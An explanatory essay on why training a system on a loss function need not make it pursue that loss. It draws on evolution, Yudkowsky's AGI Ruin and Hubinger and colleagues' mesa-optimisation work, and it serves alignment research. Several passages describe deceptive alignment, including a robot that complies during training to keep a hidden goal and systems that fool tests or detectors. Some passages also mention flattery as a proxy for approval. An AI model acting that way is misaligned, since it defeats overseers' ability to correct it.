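# Why training on a loss function does not put that loss function inside the trained system

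## Loss functions, hill-climbing and inclusive fitness

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that scores a system's outputs during training, with lower scores for better outputs. Training repeatedly changes the system to lower its score. Engineers choose the formula with some purpose in mind, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system which reaches a very low loss need not have adopted that purpose. His main example is human evolution. For millions of years, natural selection shaped human ancestors by one standard, roughly the number of copies of their genes that reached later generations, yet the resulting humans mostly want other things.

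The argument depends on a similarity between training a neural network and natural selection, so it helps to work through a small example of each by hand.

### Gradient descent

Imagine a machine with a single adjustable number, w, which is also its only output. The right answer is 3. One common loss is the squared error,

L(w) = (w − 3)²,

which is 9 when w = 0 and 0 when w = 3. The machine starts at w = 0.

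Gradient descent needs one more quantity, the slope of the loss at the present value of w, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as w goes up. Calculus gives it as 2(w − 3), or −6 at the start. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The rule is to multiply the slope by a step size, a small number that the engineer sets beforehand, and subtract the result from w. With a step size of 0.1,

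new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6,

and the loss has dropped from 9 to 5.76. The same calculation then runs again from the new position.

| Steps taken | w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 2.36 | −3.07 |

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after twenty steps w is about 2.97. If the engineer had chosen a step size of 1, w would have gone from 0 to 6 on the first step, back to 0 on the second, and kept alternating between the two forever.

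A neural network learns in the same way, but with far more numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions or more of them, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text. The usual formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how gradient descent uses each batch of text. Gradient descent calculates how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each parameter had been a little different, then changes all the parameters at once, each by its own small amount.

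Computer scientists call this kind of search hill-climbing. It makes a series of small changes, each of which improves the score. With a loss, the search moves downhill, but the idea is the same. Each step is calculated from the slope at the current point, which was −6 for the first step, and not from the shape of the whole curve. If the loss has two valleys, the procedure will therefore usually settle in the one it starts above, even when the other is deeper.

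### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning handles the common case where nobody can write down the right output in advance, but a person or a program can score what the system did. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Suppose a program chooses between A and B at even odds, where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. In one standard method, the change to a parameter is the step size times the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. If the single parameter is the log-odds of choosing A and the step size is 0.1, one rewarded choice of A raises its probability from 50% to about 51.25%. A choice of B changes nothing, because its reward of 0 makes the product 0. The reward thus ordinarily acts on the parameters from outside the program.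 The training code uses the reward to calculate the change, but the program making the choice need never receive it. Some designs do feed past rewards back in as an input, and an engineer can always describe the scoring in the system's instructions, but the method works without either.

A computer also has to be able to calculate the reward on demand, many times over. In a chatroom conversation about how AI systems acquire goals, the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss an imaginary system that learns to play the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky supposes that the engineers reward the usual accomplishments, such as slaying a dragon, because code inside the game can easily detect them, and that each accomplishment stops earning a reward once the system has managed it, so that the system learns a variety of things. He also sketches an alternative in which the engineers collect people's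 judgements of which feats look interesting, train a second system to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score, which makes the score itself a product of training.

### Distribution shift

A loss depends on the training examples as well as the formula. Suppose the right output for an input x is x², and the machine can only multiply its input by w. If the training examples contain no inputs except 0 and 1, then w = 1 gives a loss of zero. The slope is also zero there, so more training will change nothing. But for an input of 3, the same machine returns 3 when the right output is 9, which is a squared error of 36.

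A distribution shift is a change from the situations met in training to situations of a different kind. The "distribution" is the range of situations and how often each comes up. In Yudkowsky's Minecraft example, suppose the player plans ahead using a learned model of the game that is too optimistic about what kills a dragon. Its planning may then favor exactly the cases where the model is wrong. Yudkowsky says that training exposes and removes such errors as long as the system meets the same situations in use as in training. After a distribution shift, this is no longer assured. In the arithmetic case, w = 1 had always implied the error of 36, but that error had never added to the loss on any training example.

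### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection works without an engineer or any calculation of slopes. Organisms copy their genes into their offspring with occasional errors, and a variant whose carriers leave more offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation. *One-Locus Models of Selection*, an online textbook chapter from Biology LibreTexts, describes the simplest model, which is haploid, meaning that each organism carries one copy of each gene. Suppose P organisms carry the variant and Q lack it. If carriers leave W₁ offspring each on average and the others leave W₂, the next generation contains W₁P carriers and W₂Q non-carriers. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of the variant, P to Q, by W₁/W₂.

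With a 1% advantage, the factor is 1.01. A variant carried by 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. At 99%, its odds are 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as high. The number of generations this takes is the t that solves 1.01ᵗ = 9,801, which is ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924. *One-Locus Selection Models*, a set of course notes from UBC Zoology, gives the same figure for this example. The variant spreads most slowly when it is rare and when it is nearly universal. After the first hundred generations, fewer than 3% of the population carry it. At 25 years to a human generation, the spread from 1% to 99% would take about 23,000 years.

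Variants with larger advantages spread faster. The textbook chapter gives the example of a virus related to HIV in a macaque treated with an antiviral drug. A resistant variant went from undetectable in week 13 of the infection to universal in week 20. The chapter's figures are an effective population of 150,000, a generation time of about a day, one resistant copy when treatment began, and 65% resistance four weeks later. From these figures, the odds of resistance must have multiplied by about 1.56 every day.

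The model leaves out chance, which matters a great deal while a variant is rare. *Evolution Chapter 23 Answers*, the worked solutions to a textbook's problems, gives the rule of thumb that a new mutation with advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the population. For a 1% advantage that is 2%, so about 98 in 100 such mutations disappear soon after they arise, and the figure of 924 generations applies only to those that spread.

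This is hill-climbing because, in the haploid model, the population's average relative fitness never falls. In the 1% example it rises from 1.0001 to 1.0099 as the better variant takes over. The course notes quote the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem that fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, but warn that it assumes a single gene, constant fitnesses and no mutation or migration, and can fail in more complicated models. Fisher also thought that changes in climate and the evolution of other organisms offset these gains, so that in the long run the average parent still leaves about one surviving offspring.

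Successful mutations build on earlier ones. Yudkowsky tells Alexander that even a pretty good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to become common enough for others to build on, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Natural selection has no more foresight than gradient descent. *Deep Differences* treats both as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", though they differ widely in speed and in how much they can store.

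### Inclusive fitness

Counting an organism's own offspring misses part of what spreads a gene. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, W. D. Hamilton (1964) observed that children matter here only because they are close relatives, and that full siblings are just as close. If an individual carries a rare gene, a full sibling has a one-half chance of having inherited a copy from the same parent, and a child has the same chance of inheriting one from the individual. On the gene's-eye view that *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* describes, a copy counts the same whichever body it is in. A gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can therefore spread even if the carriers have fewer offspring of their own as a result.

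Hamilton's rule states when. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, writes it as

rb − c > 0,

where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both in offspring. Suppose that an animal which would have raised three young gives up one of them to help its full sister, and that the sister raises three more than she otherwise would. Then rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5, the cost is 1, and selection favours the helping. Had the sister gained only one extra, rb would have been 0.5 and selection would have gone the other way. The break-even point for full siblings is a benefit of twice the cost. Hamilton put this vividly: the organisms in his model would lay down their lives for more than two brothers, but not for any single person.

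An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would produce without help or harm from others, plus the effects of its own behaviour on the number of offspring produced, with effects on relatives weighted by relatedness. The helper in the example scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, against 3 if it had not helped. The young that the sister would have raised anyway add nothing, since the helper did not cause them. In Birch's example of an insect colony, larvae count towards the inclusive fitness of the workers who rear them, not that of the queen who laid the eggs.

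How selection maximises inclusive fitness remains in dispute. Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises when individuals only confer benefits on their neighbours. When they can also do harm, he could show only that each generation's change is in an uphill direction, towards a local maximum, and may overshoot it, as gradient descent does when the step is too large. Birch adds that the definition of inclusive fitness assumes that reproductive success is a sum of separate contributions from individuals, which excludes cases where two helpers achieve something only together. He thinks this assumption is probably never exactly true in real populations, but is approximately true under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton held responsible for building complex adaptations. Inclusive fitness is therefore a good approximation to what selection favours, whereas a neural network's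 loss is specified exactly in code. This difference does not undermine Yudkowsky's comparison, because the gap he points to, between spreading one's genes and what people care about, is much wider than the error in the approximation.

### What the score leaves behind

Hamilton words his claims cautiously. In his model, species evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In Hamilton (1964), *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, the individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to relatedness. The model requires only this appearance. Genes determine behaviour in the model, and selection across a population over many generations favours behaviour that raises inclusive fitness, whether or not any animal could calculate it.

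The second paper draws on Niko Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls. For two or three days after hatching, the gulls accept strange chicks that an experimenter puts among their own. By the end of the first week they drive strange chicks off, at about the age when chicks start to wander between nests. They are much less particular about eggs, and Tinbergen found that they would brood even the crudest substitutes if certain features of shape and colour were present. Hamilton thought this was to be expected, since eggs do not stray and a gull therefore lost nothing by sitting on any egg-like object in its nest. Generations of selection for inclusive fitness had left the gull with a response to shape and colour, and an experimenter who supplies a dummy egg creates a distribution shift under which that response no longer serves inclusive fitness.

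In both training and natural selection, the score determines which changes stay, but nothing in the procedure writes a description of the score into the thing that changes. The machine with one parameter ends at w = 2.97, a number close to 3 with no trace of the squaring. The loss (w − 3)⁴ has its minimum at the same place, so nobody could tell from the finished w which formula the engineer had used. The gene variant that spread for 924 generations has the same DNA sequence at the end as at the beginning, and selection changed only how many organisms carried it. A large network or a brain might still come to hold a description of its score, for instance because holding one improved the score, but someone would have to establish that for the particular system.

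## Yudkowsky's argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of this claim is item 16 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. He writes that training hard on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create" an internal representation of the loss that the system keeps pursuing after a distribution shift. He adds that even with a very simple loss, outer optimisation "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction".

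He gives two reasons for this. First, humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, and they are the only case he knows of in which an outer optimiser produced general intelligence. Second, he sees "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again. He states these in a single clause, saying that when a search has limited resources, the first solutions it finds that roughly satisfy the loss do not have the loss as their own goal.

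### The history of the idea

Yudkowsky made the biological part of the argument fifteen years before the list, in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He opened with a line from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who held that an individual organism is better described as carrying out adaptations than as maximising fitness. He used taste as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. Our taste buds are the same today, but in rich countries calories are now plentiful enough to do harm, and a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed the point for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish the objective on which training scores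 a system from the inner objective, if any, that the trained system uses to choose among its own options. They use evolution mainly as an illustration, calling it an "evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky puts far more weight on human evolution. He calls it "our one data point" and warns readers against explaining it away by listing differences between natural selection and gradient descent. He and Soares used it again in their 2025 book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For" (title from *Resources for Chapter 4* in the book's online supplement). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes the chapter's example of sucralose. People who enjoyed the taste of sugar were more likely to survive, so their descendants like sweetness whether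 or not it comes with energy, and they eventually invented a sweetener that provides no energy.

### The four premises

Yudkowsky does not number his steps. With the gaps filled in from the related works, the argument runs as follows:

1. The outer optimiser acts on a system only through its score.
2. Many different internal structures score about equally well in training.
3. A search with limited resources first finds the structures that are easy to build, and these pursue proxies.
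4. Under distribution shift, the proxies and the objective come apart.

Therefore the trained system does not go on pursuing the exact loss in new circumstances.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example that illustrates most of this argument. An agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. Suppose training could produce either an agent that seeks doors or an agent that seeks anything red. Over 1,000 training mazes, each would collect 1,000 points. In 100 new mazes where the doors are blue and some other object is red, the door-seeker would collect 100 points and the red-seeker none, although both navigate equally well. The example leaves out premise 3, because the equal training scores don't determine which of the two agents training would produce.

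That training acts only through the score follows from how training works. Hubinger and colleagues write it as a pair of equations:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the system's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the inner objective, and E is the average over situations. The lower equation describes an idealised system that always follows whichever policy best serves its own objective, though real systems make mistakes. The upper equation describes training, which looks for the parameters whose policy gets the best average score. O_mesa does not occur in the upper equation, so two systems with different inner objectives and the same policy get the same score. Engineers can partly change this by adding a term that depends directly on the parameters,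 such as a penalty on large values, but nobody has a formula that penalises parameters for encoding the wrong goal.

The second premise is that many structures score about equally well. In item 21, Yudkowsky explains why training does not weed out wrong goals as readily as wrong beliefs. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, which raise the loss, so training corrects them. But a wrong goal does not raise the loss as long as it leads to the same actions that minimizing the loss would. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than its goals do, as happened with the red-seeker.

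*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, gives an example from language models. Their training data does not clearly distinguish being helpful from getting people to call an answer helpful, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that in practice the models are learning to get approval. This fits awkwardly with item 16. If training scores people's approval, a model that aimed at approval itself would be pursuing its score, which item 16 predicts will not happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also say the same models have a basic impulse to flatter. That description fits item 16 better, since flattery is a proxy for approval and does not always win it.

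Premise 3 is meant to exclude the possibility that training might happen to give the system the loss itself as a goal, which the argument so far allows. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with squirrels, which hide nuts because they have an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to pass on its genes would need a brain that could connect winter, food, survival and mating, and its ancestors had to get through many winters before any such brain existed. The urge alone was much easier for natural selection to produce. They argue that gradient descent likewise tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily makes the system's behaviour more useful straight away. The squirrel is a clear case because its ancestors could not have represented the objective. The premise is harder to defend for a system that already has the relevant concepts when its goals begin to form.

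Premise 4 requires a shift that breaks the particular connection between the proxy and the objective. New mazes with different walls but the same red doors would not do this, because the red-seeker would still score perfectly. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect such a shift. In item 10 he points out that nobody can train a system by letting it take lethal actions and then marking them as wrong, so training has to happen in safe conditions and its results have to carry over to dangerous ones. In item 12 he adds that becoming much more intelligent is itself a drastic shift, because it opens up options the system never had before. Soares gives a further reason in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The best way to achieve a goal often lies at an extreme, where similar goals tend to differ widely, so a powerful optimiser will probably exaggerate whatever mismatch it started with. His example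 is a parent whose children give up their genomes. The parent would probably still love them, though doing so would no longer serve inclusive fitness at all.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusion that a trained system "does not go on pursuing the exact loss" can mean at least three things:

- Training on a loss does not guarantee that the system will pursue that loss.
- By default, when nobody makes a special effort to bring it about, the system will not pursue it.
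- With present methods, the system will practically never pursue it, whatever its developers try.

If humans really do not aim at inclusive fitness, the human example establishes the weakest version without any theory, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. Participants in forum debates about the example have separated the claim that a system trained with reward X will not necessarily desire X, which few of them dispute, from the claim that it cannot desire X, which hardly any of them hold. At least one of the eight billion people alive almost certainly understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise their own. Yudkowsky does not think it impossible either. At the start of his list he writes that all the difficulties on it are solvable in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build an aligned superintelligence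 in six months.

Yudkowsky uses item 16 to reject proposals that assume heavy training on some simple concept will produce a system perfectly aligned with it. To reject them, he needs only the lack of a guarantee that training will have this result. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the pessimist Doomimir says that evolution has disproved this "naïve mirroring expectation". His opponent, Simplicia, agrees that the expectation is dumb and hopes he can talk people out of it. But she still thinks that developers can sometimes train for X and get X, depending on what X is and how they train for it.

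To reject her view, a pessimist needs at least the claim about what happens by default, and a sample of one is weak evidence for it. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often training fails to instil its objective and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, one observed failure raises the probability of failure in the next case from one half to two thirds. The probability that the failure rate is above 90% rises from 10% to 19%, and the probability that it is above 99% rises from 1% to about 2%. Even these modest increases depend on treating natural selection and gradient descent as two cases drawn from the same distribution.

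A reader of *AGI Ruin* asked on a forum whether, if items 16 and 17 are both true, the chance of failure is 0.01%, 50% or 99.99%, and how anyone could tell. The answer depends partly on what counts as failure. If any departure from the exact loss counts, however small, failure is close to certain. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system has to represent its objective internally, and that if the network cannot represent the training objective perfectly, some error will remain even in the best case. But an error of that size might make no practical difference. The probability that matters for safety is that of a large departure, which is much harder to estimate.

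Hubinger and colleagues argue by counting that if the training situations cannot distinguish between many objectives, most systems that score well will have a wrong one, because only one of those objectives is right. Suppose 1,000 objectives fit the training equally well. If training picked one at random, the chance of getting the loss itself would be 0.1%. But training does not pick at random. If it were 999 times as likely to pick the loss as any one of the others, the chance would be 50%.

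An example in Davis's dialogue shows how much such favouring can matter. Of all the programs that correctly do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, for inputs up to a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros), a vast number give wrong answers for larger inputs. Yet even Doomimir guesses that the shortest of them would be right for larger inputs too. He insists that this is a fact about arithmetic and about a search that tries the shortest programs first, and that it gives nobody a reason to expect a trained system to want what its developers hoped it would. He is right to limit the example in this way, but it does show that the number of rival programs is not enough to predict the result, which depends on which program the search finds first.

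Any claim about what happens by default therefore depends mainly on premise 3, whose theoretical reasons item 16 only sketches. Yudkowsky adds another in item 22, claiming that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence works and that alignment has no comparable core. If he is right, a search that favours simplicity will tend to find intelligence without also finding the intended goal. He supports the claim by pointing out that natural selection did not find a simple "want inclusive fitness" solution in ancestral humans, so this part of his theory depends on the same single case.

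The strongest version of the argument is in the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, in AI Frontiers' summary, that developers "will almost certainly fail" to give AIs drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. This is a different target from the one in item 16. A system could pursue its loss exactly and still fail by this standard, because the loss might not capture what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest the conclusion on evolution alone. They add that some complications will stay hidden until late, and they concede that if all of them showed up early and had easy solutions, only fools would be in danger of building a lethal system. The strongest version therefore depends on whether developers could notice a wrong goal and correct it.

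### Item 17

In item 17, which Yudkowsky presents as the more general problem behind item 16, he argues that current training methods give nobody a general way to put a chosen property inside a system or to verify that it is there. Developers can observe outputs and calculate a loss from them, but many different internal structures can produce the same outputs. If developers had a general method for installing goals, they could use it directly instead of searching for a system that scores well on a proxy. The claim that training will practically never work therefore depends heavily on item 17, because without it a pessimist would have shown only that developers need to take an extra step.

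Verification would help a great deal even without a way to install goals. If only one training run in a hundred produced a system with the intended goal, a developer with a perfect test could keep training new systems until one passed. This would take a hundred runs on average, which would be very expensive for a large model, but it would work. If the test instead passed every good system and 5% of the bad ones, about six out of a hundred systems would pass, and only one of those would be good.

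Behavioural tests could do much worse than this. Yudkowsky's example is a system with a different goal that behaves as its developers wish to fool them. If all ninety-nine bad systems did this, all hundred would pass, and the developers would learn nothing. A test that looked inside the network might avoid this problem, as long as developers did not also train the system to pass it. Yudkowsky warns in item 27 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

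Researchers have verified internal properties in particular cases. Simplicia's favourite example in *The Standard Analogy* is a network trained on modular arithmetic. Researchers examined its internal workings and confirmed that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. Item 17 is compatible with this, because Yudkowsky denies only that anyone has a systematic or general method. Modular addition also has an exact mathematical definition, so the researchers could compare the network's calculations with it. But before they could check a network for the goal of minimising its loss, they would have to decide what in its parameters or calculations would count as having that goal.

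## Scoring well on an objective, knowing it and pursuing it

A system can stand in at least three relations to an objective:

- It scores well on the objective if its behaviour gets a low loss or a high reward over some range of situations.
- It knows the objective if its parameters or its activity carry information about what would score well.
- It pursues the objective if this information selects its actions, so that changing the information would change the actions to match.

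A system can score well on an objective without knowing what the objective is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would. The cap contains no information about water. Knowing an objective also doesn't imply pursuing it. A biologist can work out how a vasectomy will affect his inclusive fitness and still choose to have one. Nor does pursuing an objective guarantee a good score, since a chess player can try to win and still lose.

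In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies only that training a system on a loss function makes the system pursue it. His claim is compatible with a system that scores almost perfectly in training, and with one that can write out its loss function when asked.

Information about the training objective can enter a system in two ways. Training can adjust the parameters until the system's own goal matches the objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call internalisation. Or the system can learn about the objective as it learns about anything else, for example by reading about its own training, which they call modelling. Modelling alone doesn't change the system's goal. The system could still come to pursue the objective if training then turned its goal into a pointer to this knowledge, roughly "whatever the training objective is". Hubinger and colleagues think training would often put little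 pressure on the goal to change this way, because a system that understands the objective may already be scoring well on it as a means to its own goal.

### Mesa-optimisers and false alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that does this, such as a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, because the trained optimiser sits below the outer one that trained it.) Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal workings. Behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because even a bottle cap's behaviour maximises some objective, such as behaving like a bottle cap.

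Hubinger and colleagues describe four ways in which a mesa-optimiser with the wrong inner objective can still do well in training:

- In proxy alignment, the system pursues something that goes along with the objective in training. A cleaning robot that pursues the number of times it has swept a dusty floor will clean well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again.
- In approximate alignment, the inner objective is a slightly inaccurate copy of the training objective. A network might represent a reward of x² by a few straight lines that fit closely between 0 and 1 and drift away from the curve beyond that.
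- In suboptimality alignment, the system has a wrong goal and makes mistakes that happen to produce good behaviour. A robot that pursues a world with as little stuff in it as possible will clean a room if it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt.
- In deceptive alignment, the system scores well because it expects training to change its goal if it doesn't. A robot that pursues one corner of a room might go to the corner its trainers reward until training ends.

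In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five attempts. If it goes to B on either of the first two attempts, training will replace its goal with reaching A, so going to B on the first attempt gets it there only once. If it goes to A on both, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three. This plan makes sense only if the robot's goal extends beyond the current attempt and the robot knows what training rewards and expects training to stop. The robot scores well on the first two attempts because it knows the training objective, even though it is pursuing a different goal.

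These terms apply only to systems that search, but a mismatch can also arise without search. Suppose the maze agent from the red-door example does not plan and only turns towards the nearest red thing and steps forward. In the mazes with blue doors, it will go wrong just as a planner that seeks red things would. The planner is more worrying because it could find a way round obstacles that no training maze contained. Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. Item 16 is trivially true of a system with no inner optimisation, so the practical question is which information determines the system's actions, whether or not it searches.

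### A thermostat, a language model and a critic

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares its sensor's reading with 20 and runs the heating when the reading is lower. It represents a simple loss, the gap between the reading and the setting, and in a minimal sense it pursues a smaller gap, since turning the dial to 23 changes its behaviour to match. It wasn't trained, but its owners have an objective, a comfortable house, which the thermostat does not represent. If a lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off while the house gets cold.

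A modern language model can correctly write out the prediction loss it was trained on. If it pursued a low loss over a whole conversation, it would have a reason to steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as counting upwards from one. Chatbots do not do this when asked about cooking, so they know the loss without pursuing it, at least in this sense. Many chatbots have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and their relation to that reward is a separate matter.

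Some reinforcement learning systems contain a part that engineers built to predict reward. In an actor-critic system, one part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before a move and 0.7 after it, and the move itself earns nothing. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the move went 0.3 better than expected, and the training algorithm makes it more likely in future. The critic therefore represents expected reward by design. But in the usual arrangement the actor does not consult the critic when it acts, and an engineer could delete the critic after training without changing a single action. The system as a whole contains a forecast of its reward and does not use it to choose. (The two parts often share some of their layers, in which case information about reward may reach the actor anyway.)

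Engineers can also build a system that does use the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues describe one that combines a learned predictor of reward with a built-in search for actions the predictor scores highly. This system pursues predicted reward, which is about as close as a design can come to putting the objective inside. But the predictor still learns only from the training situations, so in the red-door mazes it might learn to respond to redness, and the system would then pursue redness.

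### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some trained networks do appear to minimise a loss internally. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this by running gradient descent on the examples.

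A small case shows how that could work. The prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4, followed by a new input of 3. Gradient descent would fit a rule, answer = W × input, by reducing the squared error on the two examples. The paper's loss is

L(W) = ¼[(W − 2)² + (2W − 4)²],

whose slope at W = 0 is −5. One step of size 0.3 gives W = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5 for the new input, on the way to the correct 6. A transformer's attention layer combines information from different places in the prompt. In the simplified layer that von Oswald and colleagues used, it can multiply each answer by the product of the example's input and the new input, which gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, then add these up and scale the total by 0.15. The result is again 4.5.

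They then trained such layers on random problems of this kind, with ten numbers in each input. A single layer reached the same error as one step of gradient descent, and its parameters matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from scaling differences that do not affect the output. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Even here, the inner loss differs from the training loss, which was the error on the new input, averaged over many problems. The inner loss is the error on the examples in one prompt. It could not have been the training loss, because the prompt does not contain the answer for the new input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) found signs of a similar process in transformers trained only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. The training loss there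 was the prediction error over whole sequences, while the proposed inner loss covers only the part of one sequence the network has already received. The rule fitted to that part exists in the network's activity while it processes the sequence, not in its learned parameters.

It is less clear that the network represents even this inner loss. The attention layer in the example multiplies and adds without computing a squared error. One could equally describe its calculation as a sum of the known answers, weighted by how similar each example's input is to the new one, and both descriptions give 4.5.

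One test is whether the network keeps reducing the error when the problems change. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained full transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 in the original range to 0.62 when the range was three times as wide and 27 when it was ten times as wide, where always answering zero would have given about 44. Ordinary least squares, which does minimise the error on the examples, stayed exact throughout. At least two features of the network's design contributed to the failure. Its last normalisation step limits how large its answers can be, and its attention can settle on only a few of the examples. Removing the normalisation did not solve the problem. *Towards Learning High-Precision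 Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports similar brittleness in a twelve-layer transformer and takes it as a sign that the network was not running standard gradient descent.

Evidence from ordinary language models also counts against a simple equivalence. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi gave LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, the same eight examples in ten different orders and found that its answers varied more than they would under gradient descent (*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, 2023). They also noted that the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples, while ordinary language models acquire this ability from natural text. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

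More recent theory gives the hypothesis some support. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified setting, the effect of the prompt exactly equals one step of gradient descent. This result is part of a wider theory in which a prompt acts like a change to the network's parameters. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend that theory to more realistic transformers in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, though they test it only on simple regression problems.

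The mechanism can also differ between networks with the same design and the same loss formula. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to continue sequences in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. When the training sequences came from only a few sources, the network learned to identify the source and use its memorised probabilities. With many sources, it learned to count what had followed the current state earlier in the same sequence, which also works on sources that were not in the training data. With an intermediate number of sources, it first learned to count and later switched to memorising.

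Some small transformers may therefore pursue a loss on the examples in their input, roughly within the range on which they were trained, but none of these experiments found a network pursuing the loss used to train it.

### Four tests

To look for an objective in a network's activity, researchers usually train a probe, a small extra network that predicts some quantity from that activity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem before it had written any of its answer. The probes worked nearly as well when limited to less than 1% of the values in a layer, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons. The activity therefore carries information about expected reward. But the reward was for correct answers, so the probes might equally be detecting that a question looks easy. A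 probe also cannot show that the model uses this information, and when a probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form it cannot detect.

Changing the activity shows whether the model uses it. Xu and colleagues took a model trained with reinforcement learning and set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 77.0%. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. They call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually active ones, whose removal might do damage regardless of what they represent.

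Even without that problem, the result would show a loss of ability rather than a change of goal. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 10 makes the heating keep the house at 10 degrees, while smashing the dial just breaks the heating. To show that some activity holds a goal, researchers would need to change it to hold a different goal and find that the system competently pursues the new one.

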